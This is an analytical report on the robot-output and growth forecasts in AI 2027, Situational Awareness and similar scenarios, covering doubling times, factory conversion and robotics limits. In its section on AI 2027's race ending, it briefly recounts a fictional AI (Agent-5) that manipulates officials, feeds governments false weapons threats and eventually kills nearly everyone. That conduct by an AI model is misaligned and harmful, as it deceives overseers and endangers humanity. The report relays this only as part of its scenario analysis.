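# Robot production and industrial growth in AI 2027, Situational Awareness and similar scenarios

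## What these scenarios are and how growth is measured

Since 2024, several AI researchers and forecasters have published detailed accounts of how artificial general intelligence might arrive within a few years and what would follow. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the best-known accounts, AIs design robots, the robots build factories, and the factories make more robots, so physical production grows faster and faster. This process is called an industrial explosion. In *AI 2027*, the new factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In *Situational Awareness*, the economy may grow by 30% a year or more. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what kind of forecast each comes from and what is growing.

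### Forecasts in the form of a story

A scenario forecast is a dated story that follows companies, governments and their decisions along one path. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, calls itself a "best guess" and states that its goal is predictive accuracy, while granting that it depicts one of many possible futures. Other institutions use the word "scenario" more cautiously. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes several futures for policymakers to plan against, and Anthropic presents its economic scenarios as a way to compare assumptions, without assigning probabilities or claiming to predict.

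Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives other people something to disagree with. Most of the details in a specific story are individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in *AI 2027*. Choosing the likeliest event at every step would not solve this problem, because the resulting story would be far too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

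The useful questions about the figure of a million robots a month are whether the mechanism behind it works and whether its size is roughly right. It would be a mistake to ask how probable the figure is, because no probability was calculated for it.

*Situational Awareness* is the older of the two main texts and only loosely a scenario. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the 165-page essay series in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore has a financial stake in the thesis, as Axios pointed out at the time. Aschenbrenner (2024) takes the growth in the computing power behind AI, adds the gains from better algorithms and from turning chatbots into agents,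 and extends the trend to AGI by 2027, which he calls "strikingly plausible". He lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". His trendlines cover chips and algorithms, while the few pages on robots rest on an argument from growth economics, with no comparable data series.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it engaging. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, credits that post with anticipating much of the following four years. The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful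 ending that splits from the first in late 2027. Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercises as four-hour sessions in which 8 to 14 people play out the arrival of AGI, starting from April 2027 in the story. Most runs end when superintelligence appears, before the robot build-up, so the exercises mostly did not cover it. The research supplements deal with computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, while the robot economy (the robots, factories, mines and power plants that AIs run and that supply one another) gets a boxed note in the main text. The team warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it.

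AI 2027 is named for its authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single likeliest one, and every robot date in the story depends on AGI arriving that early. 2027 was not their median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived. A forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spread the other half thinly over later decades. The mode is then 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Alexander suggested at the launch that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

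### Why labour limits growth today

A company can build a factory that makes equipment for other factories, but it cannot make the people to work in them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that extra factories would be of little use today because there would be no workers to staff them or to use the machines and tools they produced. In his view, this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they make and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

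Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means machines, buildings and tools. In the standard textbook model, capital's share of income also measures how strongly output responds to more capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts that share at around a quarter. At that share, doubling every machine in the economy while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by 2 to the power of ¼, a gain of about 19%. Doubling the machines again raises output by another 19%. The economy then has four times the machinery and four times the repair and replacement costs, but only 41% more output. Eventually the extra output no longer covers the upkeep, and building more machines stops being worthwhile. This is also why adding machines explains so little of modern income growth, most of which has come from better ways of doing things.

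If robots could do all physical work and AIs could direct them, factories could produce their own workers. Doubling the machines and the robots together would double output, which could then be used to build more of both. Aschenbrenner makes this case in a footnote, borrowing the image of "factorio-world" for a planet on which factories build factories until they cover the surface. He writes that this is impossible today because a fixed labour force holds capital back, and that full automation would remove that constraint. The process requires a whole supply chain rather than a single robot that copies itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop that runs from mines through parts, robots and whole factories to power plants and the chips needed to train the AIs that control the robots.

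If machines could not do all of the work, the supply of workers would again limit production, though at a higher level. Binder accepts this but thinks it matters less than it seems to. If humans must still handle one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twenty-fold before it runs short of people. That figure holds only if the released workers can all do the remaining task. If the task took years to learn, the shortage would come much sooner.

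Fast growth also requires somebody to want to keep reinvesting. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) formalizes this as a condition that the machines and artificial labour together generate enough saving to pay for maintaining and extending the automation. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the same question, asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another reader answered that rival powers in an arms race can absorb any amount of production. That is possible, but fast growth would then depend on politics as well as engineering.

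Most mainstream economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The same series argues that this is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. That forecast may well be correct, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides automation into three stages, and later writers have used its names for them. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work under instruction from AIs. The second is fully autonomous robot factories. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building.

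### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasters in this field switch between growth rates and doubling times, often within a paragraph. Converting one to the other takes a single line. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has multiplied by (1 + g)^T after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

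An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, since ln(2)/ln(1.035) is 0.693/0.0344. The world economy is growing at close to that rate. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 as 3.1%, a doubling time of nearly 23 years. At 30% a year, the doubling time falls to about 2.6 years (0.693/0.262), and at 100% it is exactly one year. Aschenbrenner also mentions "multiple doublings a year", and two doublings a year is growth of 300%.

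| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 20 years | 1.4 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 300% | 6 months | about 1 million |

The last column shows why nobody projects the higher rates very far ahead. Production could conceivably grow 100% a year for a few years, but ten years of such growth would multiply it a thousandfold, and the supply of energy, materials and land would become the main issue long before then.

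The formula applies to growth measured from one year to the next, but some authors quote continuous rates, for which the doubling time is ln 2 / g. The difference is too small to notice at ordinary growth rates, but it matters at rates as high as these. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of 10 months for an economy growing at 0.8 per year. Reading the 0.8 as 80% a year and using the yearly formula would give 14 months.

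Changes in the growth rate are often measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Raising 3.5% annual growth by one order of magnitude gives 35%. In *AI 2027* growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. That multiplies the growth rate by roughly 32, to a little over 110% a year, so the economy doubles in about eleven months. The factor of 32 applies to the growth rate, not to the size of the economy. An economy growing at 35% a year is growing one order of magnitude faster than today's, but it needs almost eight years to become ten times as large. Aschenbrenner mostly uses the term for amounts, specifically of computing power, rather than for growth rates.

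### What is doubling

In these texts, a doubling time can refer to the number of robots made each year, the number of robots in existence, or total production.

If a group of factories makes a million robots a month and never expands, its output stays at 12 million a year. Starting from nothing, the stock of robots reaches 12 million after one year and 24 million after two, so it doubles in the second year. The next doubling, to 48 million, takes two years, and the one after that takes four, even if no robot wears out. A one-year doubling of the robot population is therefore not enough to tell whether robots are building more factories.

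Total production can grow at a different rate from both. Suppose robot-making accounts for a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3.5%. In the first year, overall growth is only 3.6%. After ten such years, robot-making would be about two-fifths of all production, and the economy would be growing at more than 40% a year. The three quantities have the same doubling time only once the whole system, including robots, factories, mines and power plants, is growing at the same pace. During a ramp, the period in which a new product goes from its first units to full output, their growth rates can differ widely.

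Forethought's note defines its robot doubling time as the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work in the world. The most recent doubling took six years. But one of the note's two ways of estimating the doubling time compares the value a factory adds in a year with the value of its equipment, which measures how fast capital in general can reproduce. For the earlier stage, in which people still do the work, the note uses productivity gains instead. Binder's doubling time is for physical output as a whole.

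Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction. GDP weights goods and services by their prices, and an industrial explosion would change those prices drastically. If factories make ten times as many motors and each sells for a tenth as much, dollar sales stay the same. Services that people insist on getting from other people could also take up a growing share of spending and hold down GDP growth. Aschenbrenner, whose 30% is a rate of economic growth, concedes that human nannies and legally protected lawyers would slow measured growth. An industrial explosion could therefore be under way even if GDP were growing slowly.

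*AI 2027* gives two of these measures in consecutive sentences. The first is output, at a million robots a month. The second is the doubling time of the entire economy of its special economic zones, where governments waive red tape and AI plans the building of factories. That economy would take about a year to double if it were cut off from human suppliers. Neither number can be calculated from the other.

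## The robot production schedule in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings. In both, robot output is due to reach a million a month during 2028, but on different dates. The endings split in October 2027. By then OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, is using an AI called Agent-4 that its researchers suspect of working against them. A committee of executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

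| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives | OpenBrain is using a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read |
| February 2028 | – | The US and China announce special economic zones; OpenBrain starts converting car factories |
| April 2028 | – | Superintelligence arrives |
| May 2028 | – | The zones are working |
| Mid-2028 | The US and China set up zones at some point in the year | Projected date for a million robots a month |
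| End of 2028 | Output reaches a million robots a month | Growth continues, with no figure |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded and new ones open worldwide | Robots are commonplace |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean | – |

### The race ending

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027 and makes itself indispensable to officials over the following months. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the US. Both governments set up special economic zones (SEZs) to arm themselves faster. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for the high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories.

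Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest to make weapons and consumer goods. AI 2027 dates the zones only to 2028, but it first mentions them in a passage set in the middle of that year, so the factories may have only about six months to reach a million robots a month.

In AI 2027, the existing zones are full by late 2029, and investors who have become trillionaires support creating more. By early 2030 the new zones are also full, as is much of the ocean. For about three months the AIs cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, building around the places where people live, until they kill nearly everyone in mid-2030.

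### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, OpenBrain gives up its lead over China to rebuild its AI in a safer form. By February 2028 its new model, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the two governments announce their zones. Safer-3 can design robots very quickly because it has good simulations and needs less real-world testing than human engineers would. It can also build on existing industry, since AI 2027 assumes that Tesla and other companies have already produced large fleets of robots by 2027, with factories to match. The slow steps are buying, assembling and moving equipment.

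In AI 2027, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion at this point, so it can pay for the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The factories' owners expect huge profits and are eager to partner with it. The AI Futures Project reasons that the US builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario then has output heading for a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

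The "slowdown" branch therefore reaches a million about six months before the "race" branch, even though its superintelligence arrives about four months later. The name "slowdown" refers only to the pause in AI development. Still, it is odd that the branch with the later and more cautious AI builds robots faster, and the scenario doesn't explain why.

One possible reason is that the earlier date is only a projection made in February. In May there still aren't enough robots to take everyone's jobs, and the October chapter mentions exponential growth in robots and factories without giving a number. The way the team wrote the second ending may matter more, and probably nobody reconciled the two schedules. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, in October 2025 that the team had looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome,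 because they had no time to write a new one. Both endings contain the same note on doubling times, word for word.

In interviews, Alexander and Kokotajlo give the slower version of the forecast, so it is fairer to hold them to the end of 2028. Alexander told Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, on the day the scenario came out, that robot output would reach a million a month about a year after the superintelligences started wanting robots. He and Kokotajlo based this on the American conversion of car factories to bomber production in the Second World War, assuming that superintelligent managers would do it in a third of the time. Kokotajlo also described the build-up to 80,000 Hours as taking "a whole year".

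### What counts as a robot

In the slowdown ending, the figure of a million robots a month is a total for all the new kinds of robot. The AI Futures Project lists general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment. Many of the robots can't move about and would be better described as machine tools. One suggested example is a metal 3D printer far more precise than any today. Most of the new robots work in factories and on construction sites, but many are built for war, including drones and missiles. The race ending gives the same monthly total without a breakdown.

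Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a similar list that also included mining and construction robots. In conversation with Patel, Alexander instead talked about buying up car factories to produce humanoid robots.

The mix of robots matters a great deal, because a small drone, a humanoid and a driverless truck each count as one robot. Kokotajlo mentioned in the same 80,000 Hours interview that Ukraine was making several million drones a year, or a few hundred thousand a month. If most of the robots were cheap drones, a million a month would be only a few times Ukraine's output in 2025. A million humanoids a month, each able to do a factory worker's job, would be a much larger change. Humanoid production is growing quickly but from a tiny base, according to *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI. The scenario doesn't give proportions, so two people could count the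 robots made in December 2028 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

In AI 2027, robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement by May 2028. Large AIs in data centres control them over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller AI in its own body, which is good enough for most simple jobs. One robot finally passes a test proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak by going into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee.

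### Does the US build a million cars a month?

The United States produced 10.52 million vehicles in 2024, the year before AI 2027 appeared, or about 877,000 a month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025). The 2026 release gives 10.16 million for 2025, about 847,000 a month, and an annual rate of 10.75 million for the second quarter of 2026. OICA, the carmakers' international association, gives a similar total for 2025, 10.24 million, in *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*.

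"About a million" is thus between 10 and 20 percent too high, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough. A tenth of the industry would make about 85,000 to 90,000 vehicles a month instead of 100,000. But the estimate holds only if "car" includes light trucks, a class that covers pickups and most SUVs. US plants made only 1.43 million cars in the narrow sense in 2024, or 119,000 a month, and nearly everything else they assemble is a light truck.

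The step from cars to robots is weaker. The scenario assumes that a factory will make one robot for each car it used to make, though it hedges this with "might be able to". Kokotajlo argued to 80,000 Hours that robots and cars probably need similar components and materials. This is most plausible for autonomous vehicles, which a car plant could build without much conversion. A humanoid weighs far less than a car, so a plant of the same size might make several humanoids in place of each car. But each humanoid also has dozens of motorized joints, which would have to be manufactured too.

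At one robot per car, converting every vehicle plant in the US would yield fewer than a million robots a month, so converting a tenth of them would supply less than a tenth of the target. The rest would have to come from new factories, other countries or plants that make several robots in place of each car. AI 2027 hints at all of these. The first robots help to build better factories, and by June factories around the world are running day and night with newly recruited workers. It is also unclear which country's output the million refers to. In the race ending, the figure comes just after a description of American and Chinese zones together, so it could well be the total for both countries.

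### A doubling every five weeks

The two numbers in the slowdown ending, 100,000 a month and a million a month, imply a pace for robot output. The number of doublings in a tenfold increase is

log₂(10) = ln 10 / ln 2 = 2.303 / 0.693 ≈ 3.3

If output rises from the first figure to the second between February and June, those 3.3 doublings take about 17 weeks, so robot output doubles roughly every five weeks. At that rate, output would grow about a thousandfold in a year.

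This reading is generous, because nobody in the story is making 100,000 robots a month in February. The converted plants might produce that many once they are ready, but OpenBrain has only just begun to convert them. If reaching 100,000 a month took the first two months, production would have to grow tenfold in the other two, doubling about every two and a half weeks.

The race ending gives no earlier figure, so its growth rate can't be calculated. If the same tenfold rise took a full year, output would double about every 3.6 months.

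Epoch AI looked at demand shocks, which are sudden jumps in demand such as those caused by war, and estimated how a comparable shock would affect robot production today. Output of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and output of more established types every 10 to 16 months. A doubling every five weeks is four to seven times faster than the range for four-legged robots. The AI Futures Project guesses that superintelligent managers would carry out the conversion about five times faster than people did in wartime. Applying that guess to Epoch AI's range for four-legged robots gives a doubling time close to five weeks. Applying it to the established types gives two to three months, which would move the projected million from the middle of 2028 towards the end of the year or later.

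Even with a five-week doubling time, most of the early increase would come from switching existing factories, machines and workers over from other products, so the doubling time wouldn't measure how fast robots could reproduce themselves. This source of growth is limited because a country can convert its existing car plants only once.

### "About a year" and 1.5 orders of magnitude

*AI 2027* gives much slower figures for the growth of the robot economy as a whole. It puts the doubling time at about a year at the end of 2028. This figure assumes zones cut off from human suppliers, and the AI Futures Project expects the true doubling time to be shorter. According to a footnote, trade helps most at the beginning, when the robot economy is small and there is plenty of human-made equipment to buy up or strip for parts. Later it needs more than people can sell it, but by then it can make more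 for itself.

The second figure is the acceleration of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which a separate footnote defines in terms of doubling times. If the economy doubles every 20 years today, growth one order of magnitude faster means a doubling in two years, and two orders of magnitude means a doubling in 0.2 years. Each order of magnitude divides the doubling time by ten. For 1.5 of them, the calculation is

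20 years / 10^1.5 = 240 months / 31.6 ≈ 7.6 months

An economy growing at that pace triples every year, so it doubles about every seven and a half months. This follows from the authors' definition. Multiplying the annual percentage by 32 would instead give a doubling time of eleven months.

A doubling time of 7.6 months is compatible with "about a year". Going from a 20-year doubling to a one-year doubling is a 20-fold acceleration, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The one-year figure leaves out trade, so an actual doubling time of seven or eight months would fit. The dates may also differ, since one figure is for the end of 2028 and the other describes a change spread over "a few years". By the same measure, a five-week doubling is 2.3 orders of magnitude faster than today's growth, which is further evidence that it describes a short ramp in one kind of product and couldn't be the growth rate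 of a whole economy.

The events AI 2027 describes for 2029 are harder to reconcile with either doubling time. If robot output starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, factories would make about 22 million more robots by the end of February 2030. With a doubling time of 7.6 months, they would make about 28 million. US vehicle plants make that many units in two to three years, and it is far too few to fill large parts of the ocean, even with the factories and solar panels that would accompany the robots. A thousandfold expansion over the same 14 months might be enough, but that would require a doubling every six weeks.

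AI 2027 does suggest that a mature robot economy could eventually double in weeks, by analogy with plants and insects. Its story seems to require growth like this during 2029, within about a year of the first million-robot month, but the only numbers it gives for the build-up are the slower ones. So even if "about a year" is plausible, it doesn't follow that the rest of the race ending's timetable is.

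### How sure the authors are

The AI Futures Project repeatedly says that it is not very confident in AI 2027's robot production schedule. It calls its estimate of the factory conversion speed a reasonable guess and adds that "of course we are very uncertain". On doubling times, the team compares itself to the inventors of the steam engine, if someone had asked them how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars and when the first such factory would exist.

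Kokotajlo told Patel that the year might turn out to be several years, or less than one. He was "relatively bullish" about reaching a robot economy within a year of superintelligence, and less confident about the more exotic technology that comes after it. Alexander said in the same conversation that he and Kokotajlo had recently argued about whether making a million robots a month after one year was possible.

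When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption of new technology would delay the build-up, he answered "Enormously" and said this was why it took as long as a year. He argued that past mobilizations had faced the same obstacles, so a forecast based on them already includes the delay. To change his mind, a critic would have to name a specific bottleneck that superintelligence couldn't get around faster than people could. This is a fair reply to general complaints about red tape if governments treat the build-up as they would a war, but the delays in past mobilizations are a poor guide if they treat it as an ordinary industrial boom.

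These doubts add to the doubt about when superintelligence arrives. For 2025 and 2026, the AI Futures Project mostly extended straight trend lines in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research itself, and each guess depends on the one before. The scenario's robot dates all fall after October 2027, by which point the project is trying to work out the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it likens to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

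In the AI 2027 story, AIs take the whole of 2027 to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At five times faster, it would take ten weeks, and production could reach a million robots a month as early as the spring of 2028. At five times slower, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031 and production would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2032, or at the end of 2034 if the build-up took three years instead of one.

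## The industrial explosion in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner describes much the same robot economy as *AI 2027* but gives no schedule for robot output. He also gives fewer dates as he moves from software to factories.

### From AGI to robot factories

Aschenbrenner's scenario starts with AGI in about 2027, meaning AI that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He estimates that the data centres of that year could run the equivalent of 200 million human researchers, or 100 million if AI companies kept half their chips for experiments. Each would soon work at 100 times human speed. He assumes that this roughly millionfold increase in research effort would speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold, because experiments need computing power, which would still be limited. The AIs would still make a decade of progress in a year, which he thinks could plausibly take them from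 AGI to superintelligence.

On this schedule superintelligence arrives in 2028. He also gives a slower schedule, in which AIs make research up to twice as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029, when superintelligence follows.

After that he gives almost no dates. Superintelligent AIs solve robotics and take over the management of factories, at first with human workers and "soon" with robots alone. He expects as much technological progress as in the whole 20th century to take less than a decade, in the 2030s. Robots might cause "a few years of delay" for the remaining machine-learning problems, testing in the physical world, and the first production ramp before robots can build factories themselves. He never names a year for the first robot-built factories, but three years of delay after superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 would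 put them in 2031 or 2032. *AI 2027* allows about one year between superintelligence and a million robots a month, so the two accounts differ more about the timing of robots than about the timing of AGI.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to an output figure in an undated remark about "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He calls the course of the 2030s "hard to predict (and a story for another time)". Axios warned in 2024 that the essays rely on "lots of speculation and projection".

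### Where the 30% comes from

Aschenbrenner writes that growth of 30% a year or more, and possibly multiple doublings a year, follows fairly directly from economists' models. Among other works, he cites Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion. Aschenbrenner's 30% figure probably comes from Davidson's definition of explosive growth, which is world output growing by more than 30% a year. If so, the figure began as a cutoff in a definition and was not derived from how fast factories or robots can be built.

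Davidson found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the objection that such results balance on a knife edge. If machines do all the work, output depends only on capital, K, and on technology, A:

output = A × K^α

If a constant share s of output goes into new capital and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate s × A × K^(α−1). As capital accumulates, this rate stays constant if α is 1, falls if α is even slightly below 1, and rises without limit if α is above 1.

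This is a good objection to forecasts of endless explosive growth, but the scenarios cover only a decade or two. A thousandfold increase in capital would lower the growth rate from 30% to about 21% if α is 0.95, and to about 4% if α is 0.7. Whether α is exactly 1 therefore matters less than how far below 1 it is, which depends largely on whether land, ores and energy run short.

In a later chapter on military competition, Aschenbrenner is more cautious. He calls growth in the "10s of percent a year" plausible and doesn't repeat the multiple doublings. At 20% a year, the economy would take 3.8 years to double.

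### Hanson's growth modes

Aschenbrenner shows that the world economy's growth rate has changed before with a table of "growth modes", long periods in which world output grew at a roughly steady rate. The last column here was added for this report and is calculated from his doubling times.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | – |
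| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times faster |
| Science/commerce | 1730 | 58 years | 15 times faster |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4 times faster |
| Superintelligence? | 2030? | ??? | – |

The figures in the first four rows come from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Since nobody recorded world output for most of history, Hanson relied on estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked them out from population figures. He then looked for the sum of four exponential curves that came closest to the resulting 54 data points:

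W(t) = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/d₃) + a₄ × 2^(t/d₄)

W is world output at time t, each d is the doubling time of one mode, and each a sets that mode's size. Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BC as today. The average error was 1.8%.

In Hanson's table, a mode begins to dominate when its term becomes the largest of the four. By that definition, "2030?" would mean that the superintelligence economy is bigger than the industrial one by 2030, a year or two after superintelligence arrives. That is hard to reconcile with a delay of a few years for robots. Aschenbrenner probably means only that the change might start around then.

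Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year mode. The May 2000 revision of his paper lists it with two question marks instead of a name, and he suspects that it appears only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of curves. He preferred a different fit, which combines two modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a controls how abruptly one mode replaces the other. This version needs only three modes, has as many adjustable numbers and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. But it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15, and industry starts to dominate in 2020 instead of 1903, so the data don't determine that date to within a century.

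There is even less evidence for the hunting mode. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one about every 220,000 years. The figure in the table depends almost entirely on those two guesses. Hanson later conceded, in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras is "pretty poor".

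Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that the next acceleration would resemble one of four earlier ones. There were four because he also counted the growth of animal brains as a mode before hunting. Applying each to today's 15-year doubling time gives a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. A similar method for the date gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. There is no good reason to pick 2032, which is close to Aschenbrenner's 2030, over the other three, one of which had passed long before Hanson wrote. His preferred three-mode fit gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

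Hanson's summaries of the forecast have also shifted. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an announcement to a mailing list, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the May 2000 revision, he put it at perhaps as little as two weeks and found a dramatic change within a century "hard to escape". The abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives a doubling time in days, but there the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

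In the method's one success, the four-mode fit used only data up to 1900 and predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the 20th century. It grew 37-fold. The three-mode fit predicted 22-fold growth. But the industrial mode was already under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the method can extend a mode that has begun, which is much easier than foreseeing a new one.

The historical record could reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate growth modes, as Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* takes that view, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy. If that pattern continued, output would become infinite in finite time, which is impossible. When Hanson fitted a curve of this type, it reached infinity in 2004.

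Hanson forecasts much slower growth when he starts from a mechanism instead of a historical pattern. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes another of his papers, an economic model of machine intelligence in which world output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. That rate is far closer to Aschenbrenner's 30% than to a doubling every two weeks.

Aschenbrenner doesn't rely heavily on the table. In the caption, he claims only that a shift in growth is "not unprecedented", and he leaves the new doubling time blank. This limited use of the table is reasonable. The case for another shift has to rest on the claim that machines will be able to do all physical work, which depends on robotics.

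### Is the obstacle hardware or software?

Aschenbrenner writes that he used to take seriously the objection that robotics lags far behind other AI. He now believes that robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved", though he offers no evidence about hands, motors or sensors. He thinks the remaining problem is machine learning. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but there is no comparable record of robot movements, so developers have to find substitutes, such as taking a model that already understands images and text and training it in simulation. If people don't solve this before AGI, he expects hundreds of millions of AI researchers to do so afterwards.

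The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, set out the opposing case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). Most industrial robots still use suction cups or a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He has a commercial interest in the question, as Aschenbrenner does in AGI, because he sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to defend them to investors who prefer humanoids.

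Brooks's main argument is about touch. Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids mainly on video of people at work, and he thinks such video leaves out most of what the hands are doing. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she took about four times as long, fumbling and dropping matches, although she could still see and could feel with the rest of her hand.

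Brooks also disputes the analogy with language models. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in a form that kept what people needed to understand them. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, and better algorithms can't make up for the missing data until someone builds hardware that can record it.

One way to test whether hardware or software is holding robots back is to have a person control the robot. If only the software were lacking, a skilled operator should be able to do almost any manual job through the robot's hands. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who reports that operators have no sense of touch, get no force feedback at the wrists, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Their precision is one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.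 The control equipment causes some of these limits, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the hardware is nearly finished.

Developers have since begun to collect touch data on a larger scale. In November 2026 a subsidiary of the Chinese company Ant Group released a touch model for robot hands, trained on nearly 5,000 hours of readings from three types of sensor, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026).

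Training on video has also worked better than Brooks's argument might suggest. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model that learned from 50,000 hours of first-person human video before some further training on robots. On a simulated benchmark, it completed 92% of the tasks in tidy scenes like those it had trained on but 69% in randomized scenes, so its failure rate nearly quadrupled. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticized, presented a model in October 2026 that carries learned skills over to unfamiliar homes and objects. If it works as well outside the company's demonstrations, it will count against Brooks's complaint that robot hands don't generalize beyond the task in the video.

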